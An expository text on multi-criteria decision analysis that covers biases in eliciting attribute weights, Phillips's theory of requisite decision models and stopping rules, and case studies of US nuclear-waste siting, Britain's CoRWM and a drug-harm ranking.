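$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

Suppose a house-buyer's real weights are 0.60 for location and 0.40 for price. Location ranks first, so the formula gives it 0.75. The analyst then splits location into closeness to the centre (0.35) and quiet streets (0.25). Price now ranks first and gets 0.61, so location's total weight falls from 0.75 to 0.39, even though the buyer answered every question correctly.

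### Weighting one branch at a time

Comparing twenty attributes at once is hard, so analysts usually ask people to weight the main branches of the tree and then divide each branch's weight among its parts. This makes a branch less likely to gain weight just because it contains more detail. But it also creates a different problem, which Marttunen and colleagues call the asymmetry bias in their 2018 review.

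In their example, branch A has two objectives and branch B has five, and all seven matter equally. Each should therefore have a weight of 1/7, so branch B needs two and a half times the weight of branch A. But a person comparing only the branches' labels may well give them equal weight. Each objective in A then gets 0.25 and each one in B gets 0.10. To avoid this, she would have to keep in mind the number of objectives in each branch and all their ranges.

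This *asymmetry effect* means that a group that adds an objective to promote its concerns can instead lower their average weight. Suppose branch B holds five residents' concerns and a residents' group asks for a sixth, the smell from the treatment works. If the branch keeps its weight of 0.50, the average weight of a residents' concern falls from 0.10 to 0.083, and branch A's weight stays the same. If people had weighted all the objectives at once, splitting bias would probably have increased the residents' total weight.

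Weighting by branches also makes small weights smaller, since an objective with a fifth of the weight in a branch that has a fifth of the total gets only 0.04. In *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, Stillwell and colleagues (1987) had 37 non-experts compare nuclear power, coal, and a package of geothermal energy and conservation. The ratios between high and low weights were larger when participants worked through the branches than when they weighted all the attributes together.

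### The weights in 61 real models

Most of these experiments used students and invented decisions. Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in 61 published environmental and energy cases from 25 countries, with 230 sets of weights. Some sets came from one person and others were group averages. The number of lowest-level objectives ranged from 3 to 51, with a median of 13.

| Lowest-level objectives | Cases | Average weight | Weights of 0.02 or less | Weights of 0.05 or less |
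|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 3 | 0.26 | 0% | 4% |
| 6 to 10 | 19 | 0.12 | 8% | 20% |
| 11 to 15 | 20 | 0.07 | 19% | 46% |
| More than 15 | 19 | 0.04 | 41% | 70% |

In the largest trees, about two-fifths of the objectives had so little weight that they could change which option ranked first only if its lead was less than 2 points out of 100. Such low weights may be right where the options hardly differ on those objectives, and much of the effect comes from dividing the total weight among many objectives, since twenty equal weights would be 0.05 each. But a group whose concern is included in such a tree has little reason to assume that the concern affects the result.

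Adding objectives can also reduce the weight of the most important one. In three cases with 17 to 27 objectives, the five to eight least important together had as much weight as the most important. Some methods make this hard to avoid, such as the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which was used in twenty of the cases. In it, people compare objectives in pairs, traditionally on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Even if someone rates one objective 9 against each of the others, its weight is only 9/(*n* + 8), where *n* is the number of objectives. That is 0.75 with four objectives, 0.50 with ten and 0.19 with forty.

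The researchers looked for the asymmetry effect in 103 sets of weights from 23 cases with lopsided trees. In 71 per cent of the sets, objectives in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than objectives in the largest. In about a third, the difference roughly matched the difference in branch size, as it would if people had given the two branches equal weight. These results fit the asymmetry effect but don't prove the weights were wrong. A small branch may hold one broad objective, such as cost, while a large one holds ten narrow indicators of river ecology, each of which should count for less.

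A second test gives weaker support than it seems to. In 20 sets, the objective with the highest weight was not in the branch with the highest weight, and in 17 of those sets its branch had the fewest objectives. But an objective in a lower-weighted branch can rank first only if it takes a large share of that branch's weight, which is much easier when the branch has few other objectives.

The review found no sign of *equalising bias*, a tendency to give all objectives similar weights. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan's *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* describes it as one of the main biases in this field. In 96 sets of weights on two to four main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5 per cent of the sets were close to equal. People were therefore not simply dividing the points evenly, but they may still have moved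 part of the way towards equal shares. With the same *λ* of 0.4, someone whose real weights on four main objectives ran from 0.08 to 0.55 would state weights from about 0.15 to 0.43.

Environmental objectives appeared in 56 of the 61 cases and social objectives in only 39, but the other 22 teams did not necessarily overlook effects on people. The researchers had searched for cases using words such as "environment", "water" and "forestry", and they sorted the objectives partly by their own judgement. They classed objectives in ten cases separately as "socio-economic", so at least 12 cases had neither social nor socio-economic objectives. In some of these, the options may have had similar effects on people. Analysts may also have dealt with a concern outside the weighting, as they did in three cases where they compared costs with the overall scores afterwards. To find out whether a team overlooked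 social effects, someone would have to check how the options in that decision affected people and who had considered those effects.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The biases are better documented than ways to reduce them. *System debiasing*, a set of 2017 seminar slides from Aalto University, notes that very little work has been done on reducing bias in practice.

The most basic remedy for *range insensitivity*, the mistake Monat's car-buyer made, is to show people the ranges. The same mistake is easy to make when the list of options changes. Suppose the options differ in cost by €100,000, cost has a weight of 0.20, and someone adds an option that widens the difference to €500,000. If every euro is worth the same, the weight should rise to 0.56. If it stays at 0.20, each euro counts for a fifth as much as before. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility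 Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that weights based on the range people intuitively had in mind were no better than weights set for stated ranges. This counts against Monat's proposal to let people set the ends of the scale from imagination.

Swing weighting helps, as Fischer's results showed, and Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, prefer it to direct questions about importance. But it is harder to use near the top of a tree, where a broad objective such as "environment" has no single range. Without clear ranges, people can commit to strange trade-offs. In one wind-farm study in the review, a stakeholder gave one point on a ten-point scale of public acceptance seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment. Taken literally, her weights meant she would spend €819 million to gain that point.

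*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) recommends weighting by branches as a remedy for splitting bias, while Marttunen and colleagues warn that this method is prone to the asymmetry effect. An analyst can reconcile the recommendation with the warning by checking the weights across branches. In the example with seven objectives, one objective in branch A has a weight of 0.25, and two from branch B have a combined weight of 0.20. The analyst asks whether the person would rather improve the first objective than both of the others. If all seven matter equally to her, she will say no, and branch B needs more weight. The check follows from what a weight means, but nobody seems to have measured how much it improves weights in practice. Only one of the 61 cases clearly reported weighting all the objectives together, so the review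 could not compare that procedure with weighting by branches.

As a broader check, the analyst can have the same person weight the same objectives in a differently shaped tree and ask her to explain any large change. The experiments on splitting are good evidence that this exposes the problem, though she still has to decide which weights she stands by. Pöyhönen recommends asking such questions throughout the weighting and reports that learning about the method reduced the biases in small groups, but the residents at the lake are a reason not to rely on training alone. Hämäläinen and Alaja also suggest building balanced trees, which few teams do. Only five of the 61 had the same number of objectives in every branch. A team that merges or invents objectives just to make the branches match would create a new distortion.

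Finally, the analyst can correct the weights afterwards, as Jacobi and Hobbs propose. The electricity manager gave the environment a weight of 0.41 when it was one of two items, and a total of 0.51 when it made up three of four. Its equal starting share rose by 1/4, from 1/2 to 3/4, and its weight rose by 0.10. Under the simple formula, *λ* is therefore 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, and her real weight is (0.41 − 0.4 × 1/2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.35.

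The corrected weights are reliable only if the manager started from equal shares and was pulled toward them equally strongly both times. Each person's weights also have to be corrected with that person's own *λ*. Pöyhönen's consistent participant gave one objective 0.77 and the other 0.23. The manager's *λ* would change these weights to 0.95 and 0.05, nearly removing an objective that the participant had weighted consistently. Jacobi and Hobbs collected two sets of weights from each employee, so individual comparisons are possible. Even so, an analyst should show people the corrected weights, and what they imply for the choice, before using them.

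## Deciding when the model is good enough

An analyst can always interview one more person, split one more branch or ask for the weights again. Each step might reveal something but takes time, so somebody has to decide when to stop. In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), Lawrence Phillips proposed that the people who own the problem should judge by their own reactions whether the model is requisite, meaning sufficient to resolve the problem.

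### Building until nobody has anything to add

Phillips's theory amounts to a procedure:

1. The analyst and the people responsible for the decision build a first model from what they already know.
2. The analyst shows them its results.
3. Anyone who feels uneasy about a result says so, and the group looks for the cause.
4. The group revises the model, or its members change their minds, and they look at the new results.
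5. They run sensitivity analyses, which often give people new ideas about the problem.
6. When no new intuitions arise, they stop.

The Joneses were more or less following step 3 when their model's result surprised them and they went to look at the two toasters.

Groups usually do this work in a *decision conference*. *Decision conferencing* (2006) describes this as a two-day meeting in which an organisation's key players build the model. An impartial facilitator guides the process without contributing to the content, and encourages participants to voice their unease at any stage.

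Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, adds a second criterion, that a model is also requisite when the accountable decision maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do. He drew it from a client, Robb Wilmot, the managing director of the British computer company ICL, who in the early 1980s had £200 million to spend on developing alternatives to mainframe computers. A few days after a decision conference, Wilmot visited Phillips to try out different assumptions in the group's model, and suddenly told him to close the computer because he now knew what to do.

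Phillips still doesn't know what Wilmot decided, and says it doesn't matter. He now describes a model as a "transitional object" that lets clients explore possible futures safely, and that they may then discard. The analyst never tells them what to do. This respects the client's responsibility for the decision, but it also means the analyst can call a model requisite without knowing whether it led to a good choice.

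Experts' unease can reveal problems in a model that the analyst would have accepted. Phillips once helped a healthcare company compare the chemical agents that make MRI scans clearer. The experts agreed on the data but not on the weights, which they said depended on the patient. He asked them to imagine a typical patient, got a set of weights and was ready to stop. The experts were still uneasy because the model would not apply to many of the people they treated. They ended up with eight types of patient, each with its own weights.

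A requisite model differs from an optimal one, which would represent the problem so fully and accurately that a computer could calculate the best option. Buede (1979), in *Decision Analysis*, called the use of complex models for this purpose "engineering science" and contrasted it with "clinical art", which relies on simple ones. Phillips describes a company that had paid consultants to interview its managers, build a model elsewhere and return with the best course of action. The company felt that the consultants had not tackled the underlying problem. Phillips then built a new model with the managers, who chose to refurbish an existing factory instead of building another.

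Phillips also distinguishes requisite modelling from *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The house-buyer would be satisficing if she bought the first house she saw for under £200,000 in Zone B or better. If she saw House 5 before House 2, she would buy House 5, even though House 2 is the same price and size and has more character. With requisite modelling, she stops refining the model at some point but still compares all five houses.

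### A product that had nearly killed someone

Phillips first published the idea in *Requisite decision modelling* (1982), a case study of a British manufacturer. The firm's best-selling product brought in 70 per cent of its revenue and had nearly killed a user. The managing director feared that the government would ban it and wanted to introduce a safer design, but that design used conventional technology and might lose sales to rivals that used microchips. Over eleven months, the board rejected every proposal for change.

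Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers and drew a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and each uncertain event. The events included the arrival of the rival technology and the sales of the new product. When the managing director saw the tree, he remembered that the firm's previous product launch had gone badly, so they added a branch for whether this launch would go smoothly. The final tree had 20 paths for the new product and 30 for the old one, and described the consequences over ten years with three attributes.

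In Phillips's later account, the new product had an expected value of £81.6 million and the old one £77.2 million. A clear launch had a probability of 0.6 and was worth £88.8 million. These figures also give the value *T* of a troubled launch:

$$81.6 = 0.6 \times 88.8 + 0.4\,T, \qquad T = 70.8$$

If the tree had assumed a clear launch, the new product would have led by £11.6 million instead of £4.4 million. Adding the branch that the managing director remembered cut the lead by more than half. It did not change the choice, because the new product stays ahead as long as the probability of a clear launch is above about 0.36.

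The branch also led the director to ask whether he could justify spending up to £11.6 million to ensure a clear launch, and Phillips said yes. That limit seems too high. The new product was worth £81.6 million without any extra spending, so guaranteeing a clear launch would add only £7.2 million. If he spent £10 million on the guarantee, he would do better than with the old product but worse than if he launched the new one without it. He thought he could get close to certainty for less than half of the £11.6 million, which might well have been worthwhile. If he spent £5 million, he would have had to raise the probability of a clear launch from 0.60 to about 0.88 to break even. Phillips says the director could now tolerate the remaining risk, so the calculation seems to have helped ease his mind, even though it was doubtful.

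At the next board meeting, the directors disputed several of the probabilities and financial values. They made the assumptions more and more pessimistic until the old product came out ahead. This took three changes at once, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new product even though the directors still disagreed about the uncertainties.

The directors' agreement was reasonable, because anyone who accepted at most two of the changes should have preferred the new product by his own figures. But all three changes could have been correct even if no director believed them all, particularly if each doubt came from the person who knew that subject best. Suppose each change would cut the new product's lead by £2 million. Any two would leave it £0.4 million ahead, and all three would put it £1.6 million behind. If each doubt independently had an even chance of being right, the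 new product would still lead by £1.4 million on average, so the board probably had little to worry about. To find that out, the board had to ask how likely all three changes were to be correct, as well as whether any director believed them all.

The participants Phillips mentions were all managers, their staff or directors, and none of them represented the users. In his account, the danger to users worries the managing director because it could lead to a ban. If the model counted users' safety only through the risk of a ban, a lower risk would have favoured the dangerous product, and the people present might not have felt uneasy about it.

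### When people stop feeling uneasy too soon

Phillips's original requirement was that "all those who are in some way responsible for aspects of the decision" take part (quoted in Humphreys and Wisudha, 1990, *Techniques and Tools Providing Strategic Decision Support*). This doesn't cover people who are affected by the decision but not responsible for any part of it, such as a product's users or a factory's neighbours.

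A rough calculation shows how much the choice of participants matters. Suppose each of ten insiders independently has a 2 per cent chance of thinking of a particular concern. The chance that none of them thinks of it is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82 per cent. Adding ten more insiders reduces this only to 67 per cent, but replacing one of the original ten with an affected person who has a 70 per cent chance of thinking of it reduces it to 25 per cent. People must also speak up. If everyone in the group with the affected person mentions only half of what occurs to them, the chance that the group never hears of the concern rises to 59 per cent.

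The facilitator partly determines whether people think of anything to add and whether they say it. If the facilitator asks "Is everyone happy with this?", people may stay silent when a better question would have led them to name another objective. Similarly, few of Bond's students added to their lists without a warning that something was probably missing.

The form of the finished model may also discourage new ideas. Humphreys and Wisudha report interviews with 40 people who lived near a hazardous waste incinerator. Some were asked only for their views on hazardous waste, and others were given a complete problem, with the options, the criteria and an evaluation of each option. Both groups explored only a few issues, in little depth. People explored more issues when the interviewer gave them a scenario to discuss, and went deeper when asked to think of options and criteria. At the end of a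 decision conference, participants see something very like the complete problem. They may be more willing to question it because they built it themselves, but if they suggest no additions, that is still weak evidence that nothing is missing.

Greater anxiety does not seem to produce fuller models. In 47 decision conferences, groups facing a threat considered fewer options and criteria than groups facing an opportunity. Humphreys and Wisudha treat this as a working hypothesis because the organisations were not a representative sample.

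People can also lose their unease simply by using a model. Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991), in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, gave people a simulated production-scheduling task and let them see the results of changing their assumptions. About half performed better with this help and the rest performed worse, but all except one believed it had helped. Those who did worse kept believing this even when they saw their poor results. In *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, people with higher expectations of success were more satisfied, less inclined to think further before deciding, and more likely to want to refine their existing model than to build another. Changes in those expectations were not associated with better decisions. The two studies show that feeling ready to decide can be a poor sign that the decision is sound, though neither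 tested a facilitated group, where colleagues might challenge false confidence.

Phillips offers several replies to these objections. In 1984 he wrote that a model is more likely to be adequate if its builders hold a variety of views and use adversarial argument well, and if the specialist is neutral. In 2025 he also recommended starting with a base model that includes everything needed to represent every participant's concerns, even if some participants reject its results. The group then uses sensitivity analysis to explore its disagreements.

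Bringing in all the key players answers the objection only if the analyst includes people who will be affected as well as those in charge. Britain's committee on radioactive waste, for example, collected weights from outside groups. For public decisions, French and Argyris (2018) argue that analysts should give more attention to how their results compare with the other inputs to society's decision. This comparison offers people who were not at the conference a later chance to raise what the participants missed.

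Including every concern in the base model protects people who are present but outnumbered. It may make the model larger than the group needs, but the group can then test what each criterion contributes. Phillips describes a drug company that scored its research projects on profit, unmet medical need and future potential. Because all three criteria were in the model, the managers could try choosing projects on each one alone. On profit alone, they lost too many drugs for unmet needs. On medical need alone, they lost too many chances to make money, and on future potential alone, they might have endangered the current share price.

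Sensitivity analysis works well for disagreements about numbers already in the model, but it does little to find objectives that nobody listed, beyond perhaps prompting someone to think of one. Its results also depend on what the participants find believable. In 2009, experts at the European Medicines Agency modelled whether to approve swine-flu vaccines in September, before the trials were complete, or wait until October. Approval in September had about 75,000 fewer expected deaths and serious illnesses. Waiting could have been justified only if the probability of a moderate pandemic was above 0.84, which nobody at the first meeting believed. The agency approved the vaccines in September, and the pandemic turned out to be milder than that of 1918. One mild pandemic does not prove the experts wrong, but their judgment that the probability was not above 0.84 could be no more reliable than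 their knowledge of a new disease.

These replies deal fairly well with disagreement among the participants, but much less well with a concern that no participant has. A group can reasonably stop when it has no new intuitions, provided it treats the decision to stop as provisional and shows the model to affected people who did not take part.

### Comparing the cost of more modelling with its value

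Some decision analysts, including Watson and Brown, have treated when to stop modelling as an economic question. In *The Use and Value of Models in Decision Analysis*, Nickerson and Boyd treat a model as a source of information. The model's expected value is how much using that information raises the expected value of the outcome. An analyst who takes this approach stops when more modelling would cost more than it is worth.

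For two options, a simple version of the calculation needs only two numbers. Let *m* be the current lead of the better option, and let *s* be the standard deviation of that lead after further modelling, as the analyst expects it now. If the revised lead follows a normal distribution centred on *m*, the expected value of the extra work is

$$EV = s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) - m\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

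where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve and *Φ* is the area under it to the left of a given point. The manufacturer's new product led by £4.4 million. If another round of work would typically move that lead by £4.4 million in either direction, the work would be worth about £370,000. If the two products had been tied, the same work would have been worth about £1.8 million. This fits Nickerson and Boyd's result that, under certain conditions, modelling is worth most when the options look equally good beforehand. If the work would typically move the lead by only £2.2 million, it would be worth less than £20,000.

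Under this rule, people should sometimes stop while they are still uneasy. A buyer may agonise over two nearly identical flats, although she would lose very little by choosing the wrong one. The rule may also require a contented group to continue, if the stakes are high and its estimates are poor.

But the analyst has to estimate *s*, and the estimate will not automatically include a concern that nobody has imagined. *A Perspective on Modeling in Decision Analysis* points out that limited budgets force analysts to approximate, and treats models as expressions of uncertainty instead of objective descriptions of the world. In that spirit, an analyst could increase *s* when the group is dissatisfied with the model, or when similar models have left out something important in the past. This would make further work more attractive even if nobody knows what is missing. It would not help an outsider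 whose losses don't matter to the client, because discovering those losses would have no value in the formula.

### Savage's small worlds

To calculate whether a model needs more work, the analyst needs another model, and could ask the same question about that one. Leonard Savage faced this problem in his 1954 book, which derived a theory of rational choice from axioms. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by Savage's son, quotes the two proverbs his father used to explain it, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Someone who followed the first proverb completely would have to plan for everything that might ever happen. Savage wrote that it was "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" in this way.

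Savage limited his theory to *small worlds*, simplified decision problems in which people can list the possibilities. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) notes that he called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory anywhere else. Every decision model is a small world, so the analyst needs to know when it can safely stand in for the larger problem it simplifies.

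Suppose a family is deciding whether to have a picnic beside a lake or in the garden, and their model has only two possibilities, rain and sunshine. The model treats "a sunny picnic by the lake" as one outcome, though it could include a pleasant swim, wasps in the jam or a small child falling into the water. The model will still lead to the right choice if the family's score for that outcome reflects all of these possibilities, or if what the score leaves out is too small to change which place scores higher.

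This is the same test of importance, but it now covers things nobody has listed, so the family cannot calculate the answer. Savage thought that choosing a small world took judgement and experience, and that nobody could state complete and precise principles for doing it. Phillips's procedure gives groups a way to exercise that judgement, and their unease may be the first sign that the model leaves out too much. If something important later happens that has no place in the model, the group has direct evidence that its small world was too small, and should reconsider the decision if it can still be changed.

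### Whether requisite models improve decisions

There is very little evidence that decision conferences improve outcomes rather than just participants' satisfaction. Wood (2004), in *A study of the perception of the impact of modeling*, found the empirical research on them "extremely limited" and mostly based on practitioners' own experience.

*The Effectiveness of a Facilitated Group Decision Support System (Decision Conferencing)* (Chun, 1992), one of the larger studies, used questionnaires from participants in 22 decision conferences. Participants rated the conferences better than ordinary meetings on every criterion, including decision quality, though they were less positive about accountability and about carrying out the decision. The ratings also varied with the facilitator, the size of the group and the participants' seniority. Phillips ran some of these conferences and helped to develop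 the study. More importantly, the participants had just spent two days building a model and were judging their own decision, a kind of judgement that was so unreliable in the scheduling experiment.

Wood interviewed 24 participants from two decision conferences in British local government and surveyed 70 people from seven conferences. She concluded that a conference could at most offer constructive involvement, a strong case to which everyone had contributed, and the confidence that came with it. Whether people acted on the decision depended on many things outside the conference, including how managers handled the results. Her findings support part of Phillips's claim about what the process does for a group, but Wood was also studying perceptions.

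Phillips reports that the projects that came out best in the drug company's model had an expected net present value $1.37 billion higher than those in its existing plan, for the same cost. But this figure is based on the managers' own scores and probabilities in that model. If they had overlooked a serious side effect or exaggerated a drug's chance of approval, the figure would contain the same mistake.

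Outcomes would be difficult to test properly, because an organisation makes most large decisions only once and cannot see what would have happened otherwise. Testing the stopping rule would be easier. Researchers could take models that their builders consider finished, show them to affected people who did not help build them, and count the new concerns those people raise. They could then add those concerns to the models and see how often the preferred option changes.

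## Three public decisions and what their models left out

Most models never get that kind of outside check. The models behind three well-known public decisions did, because their builders published them and other people had strong reasons to look for omissions.

### Sites for nuclear waste in the United States

In 1986 the US Department of Energy had to choose three of five possible sites to study in detail as candidates for the country's first permanent repository for highly radioactive waste. The study would involve sinking shafts and testing the rock at depth. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, put its cost at up to $1 billion a site.

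The department had already attempted a comparison in December 1984, using three simple ways of combining rankings. A board of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, called it "unsatisfactory, inadequate, undocumented, and biased". The department then turned to decision analysts, including Keeney, and published their model in a report of nearly 500 pages (U.S. Department of Energy, 1986).

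The model had sixteen objectives. Two were to limit harm to health in the first 10,000 years after the repository closed and in the 90,000 years after that. Eight were to limit deaths before closure, counted separately for workers and the public, for radiation and other causes, and for the repository and the transport of waste. The other six covered scenery, historical sites, wildlife, disruption to nearby communities, the cost of the repository and the cost of transport.

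Panels of specialists estimated how each site would perform. Four of the department's managers supplied the value judgements without seeing those estimates. They treated the death of a member of the public as equivalent to $4 million and a worker's death as equivalent to $1 million. Trade-offs like these let the analysts convert every effect before closure into dollars. The table gives the results as costs in millions of dollars, so lower is better.

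| Site | Rock | Health and safety | Environment and communities | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff (volcanic ash) | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | **9,054** |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt (lava) | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

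After closure, all five sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99, where 100 meant no release of radioactive material. These differences were so small that the overall ranking was the same as in the table for almost any weights on the two periods.

The Energy Secretary, John Herrington, recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, which the model had ranked first, third and last.

### Why the recommendation did not match the ranking

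The obvious explanation is that the model left out something important, as the U.S. Department of Energy had said it would. *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) stated, before there were any results, that the model would not settle the choice alone and that the department would also consider the variety of rock types. The law required the Secretary to recommend sites in different kinds of rock where practicable. If salt had an unsuspected flaw, three salt sites could all fail.

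Rock variety explains only part of the choice. To cover three kinds of rock, the department had to choose Yucca Mountain, Hanford and one of the salt sites. It chose Deaf Smith County, although Richton Dome ranked highest among the salt sites. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) cites variety as a reason for choosing Yucca Mountain, the only tuff site, and Hanford, the only basalt site, but also gives other reasons.

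Hanford moved up from last place mainly because the Secretary set aside cost, which the model had included. Without cost, Hanford has the lowest total in the table. The Secretary argued that the official guidelines put cost among the least important considerations, that the estimates were preliminary, and that the department would pay for an expensive repository at Hanford only if later studies showed it was worth the money.

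The argument from the guidelines rests on a confusion of importance with range, as Monat's car-buyer's did, but in the opposite direction. Cost may matter less than safety in general, but these sites differed by more than $5 billion in cost and, at the managers' own valuations, by at most $158 million in everything else before closure. Hanford cost $4,380 million more than Richton Dome, and its advantage on the other objectives was worth $61 million. Hanford would reach the top three only if each dollar of cost counted for less than 1.4 cents, which goes far beyond treating cost as "least important" and comes close to ignoring it.

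A much stronger argument is that the department would pay a site's building costs only if it built there. The model valued each site as though the department were going to build there, but the decision was which three to investigate. Suppose each kind of rock has a 20 per cent chance of a flaw that rules out every site in it, and nothing else can go wrong. The model's top three sites, one in tuff and two in salt, would all fail with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Replacing one of the salt sites with Hanford, which is in a third kind of rock, lowers that to 0.8 per cent. The department would have to build at Hanford only if tuff and salt both failed, so it would rarely pay the extra cost. Hanford could therefore be well worth investigating even if it were the worst of the five sites for a repository.

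The department's report acknowledges that a model of single sites cannot show the advantages of a combination, and it compares the decision to choosing a portfolio. In a separate 1987 analysis, Keeney compared sets of three sites and also considered studying one site at a time.

### What else was missing from the repository model

The department also explained two smaller omissions. It left out nonfatal injuries and illnesses because they would probably rise and fall with the number of deaths. It left out the effects of waste transport on communities along the routes because these would mostly follow the number of miles travelled. The analysts tested the importance of the first omission by greatly increasing the value they put on deaths, and reported that the ranking did not change.

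But the test depended on the sites' leads over one another, which came mostly from differences in cost. Once the Secretary had set cost aside, the leads shrank from billions of dollars to tens of millions. The department's own report says that, if all the sites cost the same, Hanford stays in the top three only while safety after closure has a weight below about 0.57. Above that, Richton Dome replaces it. The guidelines gave safety after closure the primary importance, so a weight above that threshold was plausible.

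The omitted injuries could have mattered here too. With equal weights on the two periods, Richton Dome's slightly better safety after closure reduces Hanford's advantage from $61 million to about $15 million. Hanford was also $56 million worse on deaths before closure, so if injuries and illnesses followed the same pattern and mattered even a third as much as the deaths, Richton Dome would have ranked above Hanford. The department had good grounds for leaving injuries out of the full model, but nobody seems to have checked whether those grounds still held after the Secretary removed cost.

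The National Research Council's board found a weakness in how the model measured safety after closure. As a proxy for illness, it used the amount of radioactive material that would cross a boundary around the site. The same release could do more harm at one site than at another, depending on how the material travelled from the boundary to people. The U.S. Department of Energy replied that groundwater should not carry the material to the surface within 100,000 years, so the likely routes were wells and boreholes, which it had considered. The board was also disappointed that the department had relied on its own specialists, since this might hide how uncertain the estimates were.

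The sixteen objectives did not include a state's willingness to have the repository. The attribute for nearby communities described crowded schools, new roads, housing, jobs, water supplies and clashes between the lifestyles of newcomers and residents. A community could score well on all of these and still bitterly oppose the repository. Unlike the omission of rock variety, this one is not explained, though anyone who reads the scale's definition can find it.

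Opposition mattered a great deal. On the day of the announcement, the department also indefinitely postponed its work on sites for a second repository, and the trade newsletter ExchangeMonitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) warned that the postponement endangered the entire programme. All three chosen states went to court. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain. *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, a later re-examination of the model, notes that the change in the law made the comparison moot. Nevada kept fighting the project, and the federal government stopped work on it more than twenty years later without having opened a repository.

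It is hard to say whether an objective for consent would have changed the ranking. If all five states were equally opposed, the ranking would have stayed the same, but the objective might still have led someone to propose another option, such as asking for volunteers.

### Britain's committee on radioactive waste

Britain had also failed to settle what to do with its nuclear waste. In 2003 the government set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to restart the process. *Nuclear risk management on stage*, an account by decision analysts who worked on the committee's model, says that the committee's recommendations had to protect people and the environment and be able to inspire public confidence. So the committee had to consider public acceptance from the beginning.

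CoRWM was choosing a method of dealing with the waste, and left the choice of site for later. Its *Why geological disposal* lists nine ideas from a 2001 government consultation, which included dropping waste into the sea, burying it in ice sheets and sending it into space. The committee discarded the more exotic ideas before the detailed scoring. The nine options in its model were mostly forms of long-term storage or deep underground disposal.

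The committee started from a national survey of people's concerns and turned the answers into nine non-financial objectives, with 26 criteria beneath them. As NEI Magazine reported at the time, nearly 200 experts helped assess the options under eleven headings, including safety, security, the environment, feasibility, the burden on future generations and cost. A citizens' panel gave its views on which criteria mattered.

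The committee therefore had cost estimates but kept them out of the weighted total, as later British guidance also advises. This is attractive for a committee that needs public trust, because nobody can accuse it of trading safety for money inside a formula. But if the safest option isn't the cheapest, the government still has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the price. It can't use the committee's weights to settle that, because none of them is a weight on cost.

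NEI Magazine also reported that most of the options performed the same or nearly the same on most of the criteria. When options score so closely, an omitted objective can easily change their ranking. Including cost could have changed it here if the leading option was much more expensive than its nearest rival. But if storing and guarding the waste for centuries was more expensive than disposal, including cost would have strengthened the case for disposal.

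The model covered only some of the ethical concerns. The burden on future generations was one of the headings, so the experts could score it. Other questions do not fit easily on a scale from worst to best, such as whether the present generation has a duty to deal with its own waste or should leave its descendants free to choose, and what a country owes to the community that takes the waste. The committee took advice on ethics as a separate strand of its work, alongside science, public consultation and experience abroad, and its members combined the strands at the end.

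This gave them a chance to consider things that the scores could not capture, but they risked double counting. A member who had given a large weight to the burden on future generations might count the same concern again in the final discussion. A member might also leave ethics out of that discussion, thinking the model had dealt with it because one of its headings sounded ethical. The committee could reduce both risks by stating which concerns each stage covered.

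In the model, deep underground disposal scored higher than long-term storage. The committee also compared the options as a whole, without adding up scores, and again preferred disposal. Its final report, *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (CoRWM, 2006), recommended underground disposal, with secure storage until a site was ready and a process for communities to volunteer. The model had not included this combination as an option. Its scores supported underground disposal, while the provisions for interim storage and volunteering came from the wider discussion, which included ethics.

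The most public objections were about expertise rather than missing objectives. Two members, David Ball and Keith Baverstock, left the committee in 2005 after criticising how little it used science. Even so, *Nuclear risk management on stage* describes the recommendations as remarkably well received, though its authors had helped produce them.

The UK government adopted the voluntary approach and made the search for a site depend on a community choosing to participate. The first search collapsed in 2013, when Cumbria County Council voted to withdraw, and CoRWM's programme of work (2025) still lists siting among its "recurring issues". Handling an objective carefully can improve a recommendation, but the recommendation may still be hard to carry out.

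### Ranking twenty drugs by harm

David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published the third model, *Drug harms in the UK*, in *The Lancet* in 2010. The British government had dismissed Nutt as its chief adviser on drugs a year earlier, after he argued that the official drug classes did not reflect how harmful the drugs were. A group of experts met for a day and scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime, injury and damage to families.

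The table shows the four highest totals, out of 100, and how they divide between users and others.

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | **72** |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Methamphetamine | 32 | 1 | 33 |

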